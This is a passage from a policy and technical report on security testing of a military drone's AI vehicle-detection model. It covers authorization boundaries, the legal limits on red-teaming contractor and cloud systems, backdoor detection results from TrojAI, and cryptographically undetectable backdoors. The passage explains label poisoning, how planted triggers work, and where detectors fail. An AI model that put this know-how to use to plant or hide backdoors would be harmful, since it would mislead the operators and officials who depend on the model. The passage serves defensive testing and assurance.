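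The announcement contains no rule for drawing a boundary and doesn't mention models or training data. Under its phases, a system reaches initial operating capability in the build phase, but "comprehensive" testing comes in the next phase, before full operating capability. Taken literally, this order means the first units could be using the drone before testers had finished. The February 2026 manual limits this risk by requiring cyber developmental testing before every authorization decision.

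Little public evidence shows that the construct has changed how programs get approval. Five months after the announcement, the Department of War still based its cyber manual on the Risk Management Framework, including the ATO and Assess Only. In June 2026, chief information officer Kirsten Davies said an overhaul of both the framework and the ATO process was under way, with changes due "later this year", according to MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Signals More Enterprise Tech Deals Following $9.7B Dell Agreement*. It is unclear whether those changes have taken effect.

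*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that Davies approved guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September. The guidance covers software that people develop with AI's help, which is a different problem from approving a learned model. For now, a program that has to draw a boundary around a vehicle finder should probably follow the July 2025 guide.

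If the construct's emphasis on inheritance and reuse works as planned, officials will rely more often on assessments made by others, and anything the first assessor left out will affect more systems.

### Test scope can be wider than the boundary

The authorization boundary doesn't limit what testers may examine. DOT&E (2014) treated operational cyber testing as independent of "certification and accreditation", the older name for the approval process. An ATO therefore doesn't exempt the drone from testing. In its January 2025 guidebook, the office allows a test's scope to extend beyond the accreditation boundary.

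The Department of War takes a similar approach to developmental testing. Its manual calls for testers to assess changes in risk from external systems, including vendor and government supply chains, the development environment, software factories and every software distribution channel. If the labelling firm moves to a new platform, nothing inside the drone's narrow boundary changes and the official has no new version to consider, but the testers should assess how the move affects risk.

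The requirement applies only "as applicable", and testers could meet it by reading the labelling firm's documents. Testers would also need separate legal authority to attack the firm's platform, even if it falls within a test's scope.

The scope of a test can also be narrower than the boundary. If the program chose the widest boundary and gave a red team two weeks, the team would probably spend them on the drone and its ground station. The official would have approved the labelling platform based on documents and the assessor's checks, without any test attack. The fact that a component is inside the boundary is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tried to break into it.

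One test can include several authorization boundaries. The manual mentions ships and fighting vehicles, which combine many systems, each with its own boundary. The drone, its ground station and its update server might each have a separate authorizing official. An attacker could move from one system to the next, and only a test that crosses the boundaries would show how far the attacker could get.

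Program managers have to give the authorizing official all current cyber test results for every ATO decision. A test that extends beyond the authorization boundary can therefore inform the official about components outside it. If testers discover that anyone at the labelling firm can edit finished labels, the drone's official can't order the firm to fix the problem, but can approve the drone on the condition that the program accepts no new model until the firm fixes it.

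### The choice between narrow and wide

The best argument for a narrow boundary is that the official should have authority over everything inside it. An official who signs for a labelling firm's computers accepts a risk but has no direct power to patch, reconfigure or disconnect them. The official's strongest sanction is to withdraw the authorization to operate (ATO), which would ground the drones because of a fault at a company that may have delivered its last labels a year ago.

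A narrow boundary also saves time. The developer may update its code libraries every week and add images every day. If the developer's computers are inside the drone's boundary, testers have to consider whether each update changes the risk. They could easily spend the year reviewing harmless updates and miss one that adds risk.

Those who favor a wide boundary can reply that speed and clear responsibility matter little if the approval leaves out the most likely attacks. Under separate boundaries, the archive's official can report that only authorized people edited the images, the training computers' official can report that nobody broke in, and the drone's official can report that the model has a valid signature. These reports could all be true even if the model was trained on 250 images that a dishonest editor had altered. An official responsible for the whole chain would at least have a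 reason to ask how the images got into the training data.

Supporters of the wide boundary are right about the gap, but a single ATO seems a poor way to close it. The archive and the training computers serve several weapons, and their owners answer to more than one program. It would be more practical to authorize each of them separately and require every model to come with evidence, including the dataset version, who labelled it, what an assessor examined and what no one examined. The drone's official would then also need the power to refuse a model that lacks this evidence, even if the file passes every scan.

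## Legal authority to attack contractor and commercial cloud environments

The official who approves the drone could learn a lot from a test attack on the labelling platform or the developer's training computers. But government testers need permission from someone entitled to give it before they break into a company's computers, even if a weapon depends on them. The drone's program manager usually can't give that permission for machines that belong to a contractor, a subcontractor or a cloud company.

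### How a red team gets permission

The rules for red teams are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), also known as Instruction 8585.01. The National Security Agency certifies that a team can imitate an enemy without much risk to the networks it attacks. US Cyber Command then accredits the team to operate across the Department's networks. Neither step is permission for a particular attack. For a test of the drone's ground station on a live network, the team would still have to go through something like this:

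1. The authorizing official for the ground station approves access for that one event. If the team comes from another military service, Cyber Command must also explicitly authorize it to work there.
2. The system's owner and the testers agree on rules of engagement. These include a list of computers the team may attack and a do-not-strike list, which might name a server that the ground station shares with a hospital.
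3. The testers choose trusted agents, a few people in the unit who know about the attack and have signed a promise to keep it secret. They can tell a test from a real break-in.
4. The team reports its activity to the headquarters that defends the Department's networks, for the same reason.
5. Afterwards, the team describes what it exploited, and the unit plans repairs.

For developmental tests, the Department of War requires a review of the rules of engagement and both target lists before testing starts. If the attack will cross a network outside the system under test, the team must also confirm that it has the permissions it needs there.

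Red teams' authority under the instruction covers operations on the Department's own networks, but doesn't extend to a labelling firm's office. DOT&E's authority has a similar limit, because the law that created the office gives its director access to records and data in the Department, but not to a company's computers.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer-crime law, covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Under the act, intentionally accessing such a computer "without authorization", or exceeding one's authorized access, and thereby obtaining information is a crime. Sending code or commands to intentionally cause damage without authorization is a separate crime. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data, so changing a label from "tank" to "truck" would probably qualify.

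A red team needs permission to alter data as well as to enter a system. A labelling firm that lets testers log in and look for weaknesses hasn't agreed to let them poison a dataset, even if they plan to restore it an hour later.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as exceeding authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he hadn't violated the Act, because a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not by using permitted parts for a bad reason. A government analyst whose account can open the drone's training images could probably search them for mislabelled tanks without violating the Act, but couldn't legally guess an administrator's password to find out how easily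 someone could edit the labels.

Permission also has to come from whoever owns the target. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its security, including at a county courthouse. Sheriff's deputies arrested two Coalfire testers inside the building at night, even though the testers carried a letter of authorization. The county owned the courthouse, and its officials disputed the state's right to authorize a break-in. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. Although this was a physical break-in, a red team testing a labelling firm's computers with a letter from the drone's program manager would have the same problem.

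Federal prosecutors probably wouldn't charge government testers who stayed within written orders. Justice Department policy since 2022 has also been not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't authorize anyone to enter a computer. A company can still sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in some circumstances, and contractors who serve on red teams may face more legal risk than soldiers or civil servants.

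### The exception for police and intelligence agencies

The Act doesn't prohibit lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity by a law-enforcement agency or a US intelligence agency. A cyber test is protective in the ordinary sense, so testers might hope the exception covers them.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exception for law-enforcement and intelligence agencies probably doesn't cover most weapons test teams. The services' operational test agencies and DOT&E are neither kind of agency, and certification by the National Security Agency (NSA) doesn't make a Navy red team part of the NSA. The NSA's own red team is more likely to qualify, but its activity must still be "lawfully authorized", and the exception doesn't provide that authorization. The team would need another law or order allowing it to enter a private company's computers for a weapon test.

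The government could also argue that general criminal laws don't apply to officials doing their lawful duty. Courts and government lawyers accept versions of this argument, for example for undercover police work. But the government would again have to show that the duty includes the break-in, and nothing in the public test rules makes it a tester's duty to attack a company that has refused. Entering without consent could also raise a claim of unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. A program wanting to test a company's computers should ask for consent rather than rely on either argument.

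### A factory that the government owns

Consent is easiest to get when the government owns the software factory that builds the drone's releases. The Department of War assigns penetration tests of these factories to government testers. The tests cover the factory's people, processes, tools and programming interfaces, so testers might send engineers phishing emails or try to publish a model with a stolen key.

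The team still needs approval from the factory's authorizing official, who may not be the drone's. If 20 programs build software there, the other 19 would want their releases on the do-not-strike list. The team could work around this by creating a harmless test program in the factory and trying to replace that program's model.

If the factory runs on rented cloud machines, the government can consent to attacks on its own accounts and software, but not on the cloud company's underlying hardware.

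### A factory that a contractor owns

If the developer owns the factory, the Department of War leaves its penetration testing to the developer. Elsewhere in the same manual, however, the cyber working group has to work with the contracting officer to get several rights into the contract:

- physical access to the contractor's facilities, supplier and development environments, cloud infrastructure and the hardware that supports them
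- use of the contractor's test labs and of its digital models of the weapon
- help with attack-surface analysis and other test planning
- support for government-led testing in facilities that the contractor owns and runs
- source code or the right to reverse-engineer the software, where applicable

These requirements are compatible because ownership determines who normally attacks the factory, while the contract determines what the government can see and whether it can also run tests on the contractor's premises. For the drone, the developer would hire or assign a team to attack its own build pipeline, and government staff would watch, read the reports and inspect the computers.

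A right of access does not include permission to attack. It would let a government inspector enter the developer's server room and ask who holds the signing keys, but not plug in a laptop and try to steal a key.

The clause on government-led testing comes closer to permission, but it is ambiguous. "Testing in a contractor's facility" could mean an attack on the drone while it sits in the contractor's lab, with the model registry down the hall off limits. A program that wants to attack the registry should name it as a target. A usable clause would also settle:

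- whether the team may change data, and on which copy
- when the test runs, and who on each side can stop it
- what the team does if it comes across another customer's files
- who pays for damage and repairs
- who receives the findings, and how soon

The program has the most bargaining power before it awards the contract, when several companies are competing. A developer who already holds the contract can charge a lot for new rights or refuse to grant them.

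### Relying on the contractor's own test

A developer has an incentive not to search thoroughly for vulnerabilities in its own development environment. The Department of War's rule that testers must be independent of developers helps a little. Contracts should also require the developer to deliver its test plans before formal testing begins, and its data and reports afterwards. Government reviewers can then compare the plans with the attack-surface diagram and object before the test if, for example, the developer's team plans to attack the source-code server but not the model registry.

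The program can also make the developer responsible for repairs if the government rejects a product because acceptance testing found a weakness an attacker could reach and exploit. This gives the developer a good incentive to secure the drone's own software but a weaker one to secure the factory, because a badly protected registry may leave no trace in the drone that the testers receive.

Operational testers don't have much more authority. The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on survivability testing lists a review of the contractor's development and test environment among the standard activities, but a review can consist of reading documents and asking questions. Whether testers repeat the review for later acquisition decisions depends on the acquisition pathway, so a developer could move to a new build system without another one.

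### A labelling firm that works for the developer

The developer hires the drone's labelling firm, which may have no contract with the government. The government can therefore make demands on the developer but generally can't itself enforce the subcontract. NGA avoids this problem in its Sequoia work by contracting directly with Enabled Intelligence, although a direct contract still has to contain the necessary clauses.

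The program can require the developer to include test rights in its subcontracts, so that the labelling firm agrees to the test when it signs. The Department of War's manual allows for this, because it calls for similar provisions on government-led testing when a contractor's outsourcing makes them necessary. If the labelling firm refuses, the developer can choose another, which is much easier before labelling starts than after half the archive is done.

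The firm may not own everything it uses either. Suppose it rents its labelling platform from a software company, which runs the platform on a commercial cloud. The labelling firm can let a red team use a labeller's account and attack the firm's own laptops. But the red team also needs the software company's permission to attack the platform, which may hold other customers' work, such as a hospital's or a carmaker's.

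A program could still learn something with the firm's consent alone. Testers could give a labeller a set of decoy images and see whether the labeller can edit other people's finished labels through the platform's normal interface. They could also try to trick the firm's staff into accepting altered labelling instructions. Neither test requires breaking into the platform, though its terms of use might restrict the first.

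The government has more access to a contractor's systems after a break-in than before one. Under the Department's standard clause on covered defense information, a category of sensitive but unclassified information, a contractor must report a cyber incident within 72 hours, preserve copies of affected systems for at least 90 days, and give the Department access for a forensic investigation on request. Subcontractors that handle such information have similar duties. But the clause may not cover a firm that labels only public photographs of tanks, and it does not give the Department a right to search for undetected intrusions.

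### Certification and the 2026 defense authorization act

Cybersecurity certification doesn't fill the gap. At Level 2 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the usual level for companies that hold sensitive unclassified defense information, a company must meet 110 security requirements covering matters such as logins, patches and audit logs. An assessor interviews staff, reads records and checks that the controls work. Only Level 3, for the most sensitive programs, explicitly requires a penetration test at least once a year, which the company arranges.

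Even a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor wouldn't authorize testers to attack the labelling firm. Since the July 2026 pause, testers may have only the firm's own assessment.

Congress addressed AI more directly in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026. The policy must cover testing and monitoring, as well as threats such as model tampering, model extraction, supply-chain attacks and malicious model files, such as booby-trapped pickle files.

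Section 1513 requires a security framework for companies that develop or host AI for the Department, covering insiders, theft, tampering and supply-chain risks, including data poisoning. Congress wants the Department to build on existing schemes such as the maturity certification and write the requirements into its contracts. It is unclear whether the Department has finished either document.

For the drone, these sections could matter more than the certification because they mention poisoning and tampering. But a framework binds a labelling firm only when it becomes a term of a contract or subcontract, and neither section gives testers a general right to attack a company's computers. The Department could use the new contract terms to obtain consent to testing. If it asks only for policies and records, the terms will not expand what testers are permitted to attack.

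### What a cloud customer may attack

In a commercial cloud, different parties own or control different parts of a single machine. One physical server can run virtual machines for many customers, kept apart by software called a hypervisor. If the drone's developer trains the vehicle finder there, the developer controls its own virtual machine and stored images, while the cloud company controls the hypervisor, the hardware and the management service that creates accounts.

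| Target | Whose consent the team needs | Usual position |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's virtual machines, accounts and images | The developer's, within the provider's rules | Providers allow many tests without notice |
| Management service and hypervisor | The provider's | Closed to customers' testers |
| Another customer's accounts and data | That customer's and the provider's | Forbidden |
| Servers and buildings | The provider's | Some defense contracts allow inspection |

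Amazon Web Services and Microsoft let customers run ordinary penetration tests of their own systems on many services without prior approval, but forbid denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. Microsoft also forbids testers to touch other customers' assets or data. Amazon asks customers to apply before running a covert red-team exercise or hosting the servers that control an attacker's malware. Google doesn't require notice, but tests must affect only the customer's own projects.

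Under such rules, a red team with the developer's consent could try to steal the developer's cloud password and replace a training image. This is probably the easiest attack for a real enemy. The team would have to stop before trying to escape from the virtual machine into the hypervisor.

An individual defense contract can override a provider's public terms. In an addendum to its cyber testing guidebook, the Department of Defense (2019) urged testers to get cyber testing language into commercial cloud contracts. The Department's memo *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2024) required every cloud contract to include independent testing in which a certified Department red team imitates a real threat. A private company could run an ordinary penetration test, but not the red-team operation.

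The memo also required contracts to describe the accreditation boundary. If that boundary covered only the Department's virtual machines, a red team could satisfy the testing requirement without testing the hypervisor. Penetration testers needed written approval from the mission owner, the organization that uses the cloud for its work, but the mission owner can't consent on the provider's behalf. The memo was due to expire on 27 February 2025, by which time its rules were supposed to have moved into permanent policy. It is unclear whether they did or whether the Department extended the memo.

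The Department's standard contract clause for cloud services allows audits, investigations, inspections and "similar activities", including physical access to facilities that hold government data. The phrase "similar activities" seems to give only weak support for a red-team attack, because an auditor normally works with the provider's knowledge and doesn't defeat its security. The clause applies when a contractor supplies cloud services to the government. A developer that rents machines to train its own product may owe the government different duties under the clause on covered defense information.

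### FedRAMP's penetration tests

FedRAMP's approval process requires penetration tests for cloud services that handle moderately or highly sensitive data, and these tests cover the provider's side of the cloud. FedRAMP's 2022 guidance includes attacks from one customer's account on another's and from a customer's account on the provider's management system, which customers' own testers usually can't carry out.

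An independent assessor normally runs the tests, but the provider hires and pays the assessor. The test follows an agreed plan and usually lasts weeks, whereas a foreign intelligence service could spend a year on the same target. The results are therefore useful evidence that a cloud keeps ordinary attackers away from the drone's training images, but weaker evidence that it would stop an enemy who has saved an unknown hypervisor flaw for a war. FedRAMP has been redesigning its process since 2025, so the details of testing may change.

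The Department's 2024 memo required mission owners and authorizing officials to review the FedRAMP records and the Department's provisional authorization to understand the risks they would inherit. Test teams could ask for the same records before planning an attack. If the records showed that the assessor had tried and failed to cross between accounts, testers could spend their time on other targets, such as the developer's own configuration mistakes.

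### DOT&E's complaints about cloud testing

DOT&E has asked for more than this for years. In its report on fiscal 2020, DOT&E raised concerns about a $4.4 billion contract for Microsoft office software that would put classified and unclassified data in commercial clouds. It called for threat-representative tests of both the cloud and its hosting infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon watchdog flags cyber issues in DEOS, JRSS* (2021).

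A year later DOT&E reported that existing contracts didn't let the Department independently assess the cloud vendors' infrastructure, and it wanted the Department to renegotiate the contracts. DOT&E's director, Nickolas Guertin, had already raised the problem with Congress, as Nextgov's *DOD's testing chief wants cloud contracts to allow for more security checks* (2022) reports.

DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 made much the same complaint, and added that important parts of military systems increasingly sat in networks that companies considered proprietary. But DOT&E was also working with Amazon Web Services to plan assessments of cloud infrastructure and joint events where military and Amazon network defenders could compare tools and methods. Its advanced cyber team had helped assess security designs in Microsoft's online software. The providers were therefore cooperating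 to some extent, although DOT&E still lacked a general right to test.

In section 1553 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023, Congress required cyber testing of commercial clouds that hold the Department's classified data. The first operational assessment under this law ran between April and June 2024, according to DOT&E's *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)*. The Joint Interoperability Test Command, a Department test organization, imitated a real threat against the infrastructure of DoD365-Sec, the version of Microsoft's office software on the secret network. DOT&E approved the test plan and observed the assessment.

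The law and one completed test show that a provider's infrastructure isn't always off limits. But the test results went into a classified report, so outsiders can't tell whether the team reached the hypervisor or what it found. The program office had also decided not to conduct a planned early operational assessment before fielding the service. In its fiscal 2024 report, DOT&E still recommended comprehensive testing of the Department's secure clouds.

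Section 1553 might not cover the drone's training environment. If the developer trains the vehicle finder on unclassified images in a commercial cloud region, the system holds no classified data, and a red team would have to rely on the contract and the provider's consent for authority to attack it. Yet those images and the resulting parameters could end up in a classified weapon.

### Providers' reasons for refusing

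Cloud providers have a good reason to keep red teams away from shared machines. If a server runs virtual machines for 20 customers and a test crashes the hypervisor, the other 19 customers lose service without having agreed to the test. If the test succeeds, the red team may be able to read their data. The provider has promised those customers security, and some may be foreign companies that would object to a Pentagon team on the servers they use.

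Providers also want to protect trade secrets. The design of a hypervisor or a custom security chip is valuable to competitors, and a red team may include contractors who work for a competitor too. A report listing the weaknesses of a cloud used by thousands of companies would also be dangerous if someone stole it.

A provider might also worry that the government would use flaws the red teams find, because the National Security Agency, which certifies those teams, breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence. If a team found an unknown flaw in a hypervisor, the provider would want a guarantee that it would hear about the flaw at once and that nobody would keep it for intelligence use.

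DOT&E's main reply is that the Department can't fully judge the security of its missions while part of the system those missions run on is closed to independent testing. It also argues that joint work helps the vendor, since both sides can share information about new threats and better methods. Providers already have strong teams, but a customer has to take their results largely on trust, and a foreign attacker won't follow the provider's testing rules.

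The testers seem right that independent tests are needed, and the providers are right that other customers shouldn't bear the risk. Secrecy looks like the easier problem. Providers already let FedRAMP assessors examine their systems, and a contract can limit the red team to named people, bar staff who work for competitors and require immediate disclosure of every flaw. Federal law also makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization.

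To protect other customers during the test, the provider could reserve a physical server and put two accounts on it, both belonging to the red team. The team would try to break out of one account and read a marked file in the other. Success would show that the hypervisor fails to separate customers, without the team reading anyone else's data or crashing anyone else's machine. The team would still need the provider's written consent, because the provider owns the hypervisor.

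## Evidence about the parts testers may not attack

Testers who can't get permission to attack the labelling firm's platform or the cloud company's servers still have to judge the drone's model. They can assume that an attack there succeeded, attack a copy of those systems, read the owner's records, or examine the model that the contractor delivers. None of these methods fully replaces an attack on the real computers, but some provide information that a real attack would not.

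### White cards

A white card lets testers skip the break-in and study what would follow. The Department of War allows this if the target is too fragile or too important to attack, or if testers tried to break in and failed. Its test report format includes system behavior linked to "supply chain white cards", so the Department expects testers to use white cards for attacks on suppliers too.

For the drone, a card might state that a labeller has marked 250 tanks under a certain camouflage net as trucks. A referee could then change "tank" to "truck" on the operator's screen whenever a tank under that net appeared. But this also assumes that 250 false labels are enough to fool the model. It would be better to train a copy of the vehicle finder on the false labels and fly it. Testers would then learn how often the drone misidentifies tanks under the net, whether the crew notices, and how long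 the unit takes to return to a clean version.

The card does not show how likely the attack is. If the crew misses 2 of 10 tank columns with the normal model and 7 of 10 with the poisoned one, the attack causes five extra misses. If there is a 0.1% chance that an enemy has bribed a labeller, the expected number of extra misses is 0.005 per ten columns. If the chance is 10%, it is 0.5. Officials deciding how much to spend on checking labels need that probability from another source, such as intelligence reports. They can still use the card to compare defenses, for example by repeating the flights with a second sensor on the drone.

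### Replicas on closed ranges

Testers can also build a small copy of the image archive, labelling software, training computers and registry on a closed range. They can work there without a security authorization or red-team certification, and the Department of War requires program managers to budget for equipment that testers can destroy or restore. Testers could corrupt every label in the copy, delete the logs and start again the next day. No labelling firm with other customers would allow that on its live platform.

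A replica's weakness is that it may not closely match the original. Engineers would probably build it with current software and new accounts, while the real platform may have a forgotten old server, a password shared by three supervisors, or a cached model from last year. A cloud company's hypervisor is even harder to copy because outsiders don't have its code.

The Department wants modelers to check weaknesses found in simulations against data from cyber tests of the actual system. For a platform that testers may not attack, that data may not exist. Modelers can instead compare software versions, settings and account lists, if the contract gives them access.

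A successful attack on the replica is more informative than a failed one. If the team gets in through a particular setting, the platform's owner can check within minutes whether the real platform has the same setting. A failed attack doesn't rule out a weakness that the real platform has and the replica lacks.

### Contractor tests, threat hunting and documents

When government observers watch the developer's own team attack the real pipeline, they don't have to rely on a copy that may be inaccurate. They can also see which accounts the team used and whether it gave up early. The Department of War forbids test plans that leave out a component because someone knows it will fail, and testers must record any departure from the plan.

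But observers learn little about attacks that the team never tries. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's digital and AI office, warn that a penetration-testing team may look only for familiar software flaws and miss inputs that make the model err. For the drone, observers should ask the team beforehand to try specific attacks, such as changing a finished label or replacing a model after its approval.

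Threat hunters check whether someone has already broken in. The Department's version of threat hunting covers the development pipeline, firmware and compilers, which are the programs that turn source code into working software. A labelling firm may accept a hunt more readily than an attack because hunters mostly read logs and files.

Finding nothing lowers the suspicion of a break-in but doesn't remove it. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance of an intruder, and a hunt would find 60% of intruders. After a hunt that finds nothing, the chance is:

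(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) = 4.3%

The 60% chance that the hunt succeeds is the doubtful number. It could be close to zero if the firm keeps logs for only 90 days and the intruder changed the labels two years ago. A dishonest labeller who used a genuine account might leave nothing to find.

Testers often start with only documents. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components* (Smith, 2023) describes how assessors at Sandia National Laboratories, a government research center, can use them. Before testing the system, the assessors study how the developer chose the model's inputs and how good the labels are. They note the risks that remain if the owner withholds part of the system, and later record what they didn't evaluate. For the drone, that record would stop an official from mistaking an unexamined labelling platform for a safe one.

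Kapusta and colleagues would organize such evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that a particular claim is true. For example, task assignments and review records could support the claim that no single labeller could have changed 50 labels without a second person seeing them. If the firm refuses to supply those records, the claim stays unsupported no matter how many other documents the program has. Even complete records wouldn't prove the claim, because an intruder could have edited the logs.

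### Reconstructing a trigger

Anything that happened at the labelling firm can affect the drone only through the model. Government testers usually receive that model, so they can search it for a backdoor without permission to enter a supplier's network.

In trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, a computer looks for a small change that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many images. One common version reuses the formula for pasting a mark into a picture. For a suspected answer such as "truck", the computer solves:

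minimize over m and t: average of L(f(x × (1 − m) + t × m), "truck") + λ × (sum of m)

As in that formula, t is the pattern and m is the mask. The average covers a few clean images of other vehicles, and the last term penalizes large masks. The computer adjusts m and t but does not change the model's parameters.

The testers repeat this for every class. Any model will label an image "truck" if a picture of a truck covers enough of it. But if nine classes each require a patch of about 1,000 pixels and "truck" requires only 60, the model may have a backdoor. Testers can then paint the reconstructed pattern on a tank and see whether the drone misidentifies the tank.

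The reconstructed pattern often looks like colored noise, which makes it hard to paint or to recognize in the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that one team in TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on backdoors, used an image generator to turn such patterns into clearer pictures. People then tried to pick the trigger from eight options. When the trigger was a clownfish patch, 92% chose correctly, but only 5% did when it was an elephant-skin texture, which is worse than guessing. A camouflage net is more like the elephant-skin texture than the clownfish patch.

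A small patch can also fool a model that nobody has tampered with. If nearly every training image of a tank shows a gun barrel, a pipe alone may make the model answer "tank". Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans and report that they often caused false alarms. Whether a weakness was planted or accidental matters less to the drone's crew than to investigators, because an enemy can exploit either kind.

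### Looking for a backdoor in the parameters

Weight analysis searches a model's parameters, or weights, for statistical traces of a backdoor without running the model. An analyst collects many clean and deliberately backdoored models, computes figures for each layer, such as the average and largest weight, and uses them to train a second program to tell the two groups apart.

An attacker could reorder a model's internal units without changing its outputs. Analysts therefore use measures that don't depend on the order, or sort the parameters first.

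For the drone, the government might have to train 100 clean and 100 backdoored vehicle finders as examples for the second program. If all the backdoors in those examples responded to painted marks, the program might miss one that responds to a net. Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis worked less well on larger models, probably because a large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes to its weights.

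### TrojAI's results

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began TrojAI in 2020. Research teams submitted backdoor detection programs, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on hidden sets of models. Almost half the models in each set had a backdoor, and each model came with a few clean examples, according to *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025).

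The program mostly reported a score called AUC instead of a detection rate. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. One team's weight analysis scored as follows:

| Type of model | AUC in each round |
|---|---|
| Malware detection | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.99, 0.95 |
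| Language processing | 0.95 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |

The drone's vehicle finder is an object detector, which is the type that had nearly the lowest score. Results for object detectors also varied between methods and rounds. A second team scored 0.88 with weight analysis in one round. In a later round with more varied triggers, a related method scored 0.51. The team reached 0.76 only by studying how trigger-like patterns shifted objects from one class to another.

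Trigger reconstruction was arguably the more successful approach as models grew, according to Reese and colleagues, but it needed much more computation. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models in a particular round, and adapting one from images to text took a lot of work.

The test conditions favored the detectors. In one round on language models, a backdoored model entered the test only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors scored a perfect 1.0. When researchers tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers typically lowered detectors' scores by less than 0.05. Unreliable triggers still matter for weapons, because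 an enemy might be satisfied with one that hides 60% of its tanks.

Backdoored models are also presumably much rarer among weapons than in TrojAI's tests. Consider a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of all models have backdoors, 90% of its alarms are correct. If one in 1,000 does, the share is:

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1) = 0.9%

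More than 99% of alarms would be false. An alarm would still be a good reason to examine the training data or test the reconstructed trigger on a range, but a poor reason to cancel a weapon.

Repairing a suspicious model isn't reliable either. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success it removed by the share of normal performance it kept, so a perfect repair would score 1. In one published set of results for language models, the best entry scored 0.52. A program that still has clean training data should probably train a new vehicle finder instead.

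### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly find

Better detectors can't solve the whole problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, 2022) proved that someone who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find.

Their most general construction uses a digital signature. The attacker takes a normal model h and builds a new one, h′, that checks whether some details of the input form a valid signature for the rest of it:

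h′(x) = the attacker's answer, if x carries a valid signature

h′(x) = h(x), otherwise

Only the attacker has the secret key needed to make such signatures. A tester who can only run the model would have to forge one to find any input on which h′ and h differ. With a typical modern signature scheme, that could take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 10²² years at a billion attempts per second. The proof depends on the assumption that forging signatures is infeasible, as does most internet security.

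A tester who has the model's files might notice the extra steps that check the signature. The researchers therefore proved a stronger result for a simpler kind of model, in which the developer draws many random numbers at the start and trains only the last layer. An attacker can draw those numbers in a way that creates a backdoor. Even someone with every parameter and all the training data can't feasibly tell these numbers from ones drawn honestly, provided that a mathematical problem related to those behind some modern encryption is as hard as cryptographers believe.

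These assumptions limit how far the proof applies to the drone. The attacker has to control the training itself, so the proof covers a dishonest developer but not a bribed labeller. The stronger result doesn't cover the usual kind of vehicle detector. A signature depends on exact values, which sunlight, dust and camera noise would change, so an enemy probably couldn't paint one on a tank. An attacker who could send digital images straight to the model would avoid those changes.

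In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the attack to deep networks whose code the attacker has scrambled with a cryptographic technique that is still impractical for large software. A weapons program could reasonably refuse any model that arrives scrambled.

In the same year, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it. The simplest case is a model of a linear function, for which:

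f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

A user who suspects a trigger in x picks r at random and runs the model on x + r and on r. Each input looks random on its own, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the corrected answer computed from the two outputs is wrong at most 2% of the time, even for an input the attacker designed. The method also works for some related families of functions, but not for recognizing a tank. Reese and colleagues nevertheless credit Goldwasser's work with encouraging TrojAI's shift from detection toward repair.

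The proof is a good reason for a weapon program to control the training as well as inspect the trained model. The government could supply the random starting numbers and have a second team repeat part of the training.

### A thousand trials without a failure

Testers can also simply run the model many times. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually set that chance to 5%:

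(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

If the drone never fails during testing, the rule of three lets testers be 95% confident that its failure rate in similar cases is below about 3 divided by the number of trials. That limit is about 0.3% after 1,000 trials and about 3% after 100. A thousand video frames from ten flights don't count as a thousand trials, because neighboring frames show nearly the same scene.

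The rule applies only to cases like those in the trials. If none of the 1,000 tanks carried the painted mark, the trial result would be the same even if the drone missed every marked tank. Including rare cases in proportion to how often they occur hardly helps, because if one tank in 10,000 carried the mark, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 did. The enemy could still paint the mark on every tank it had.

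More trials of the same kind would lower the upper limit on the rate of ordinary failures but would not change this. The National Academies committee considers testing for every possible trigger intractable. Testers learn more by choosing triggers deliberately. Thirty flawless trials with one kind of net would put an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate for that net, but would provide no evidence about any other.

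### A planted-poison exercise

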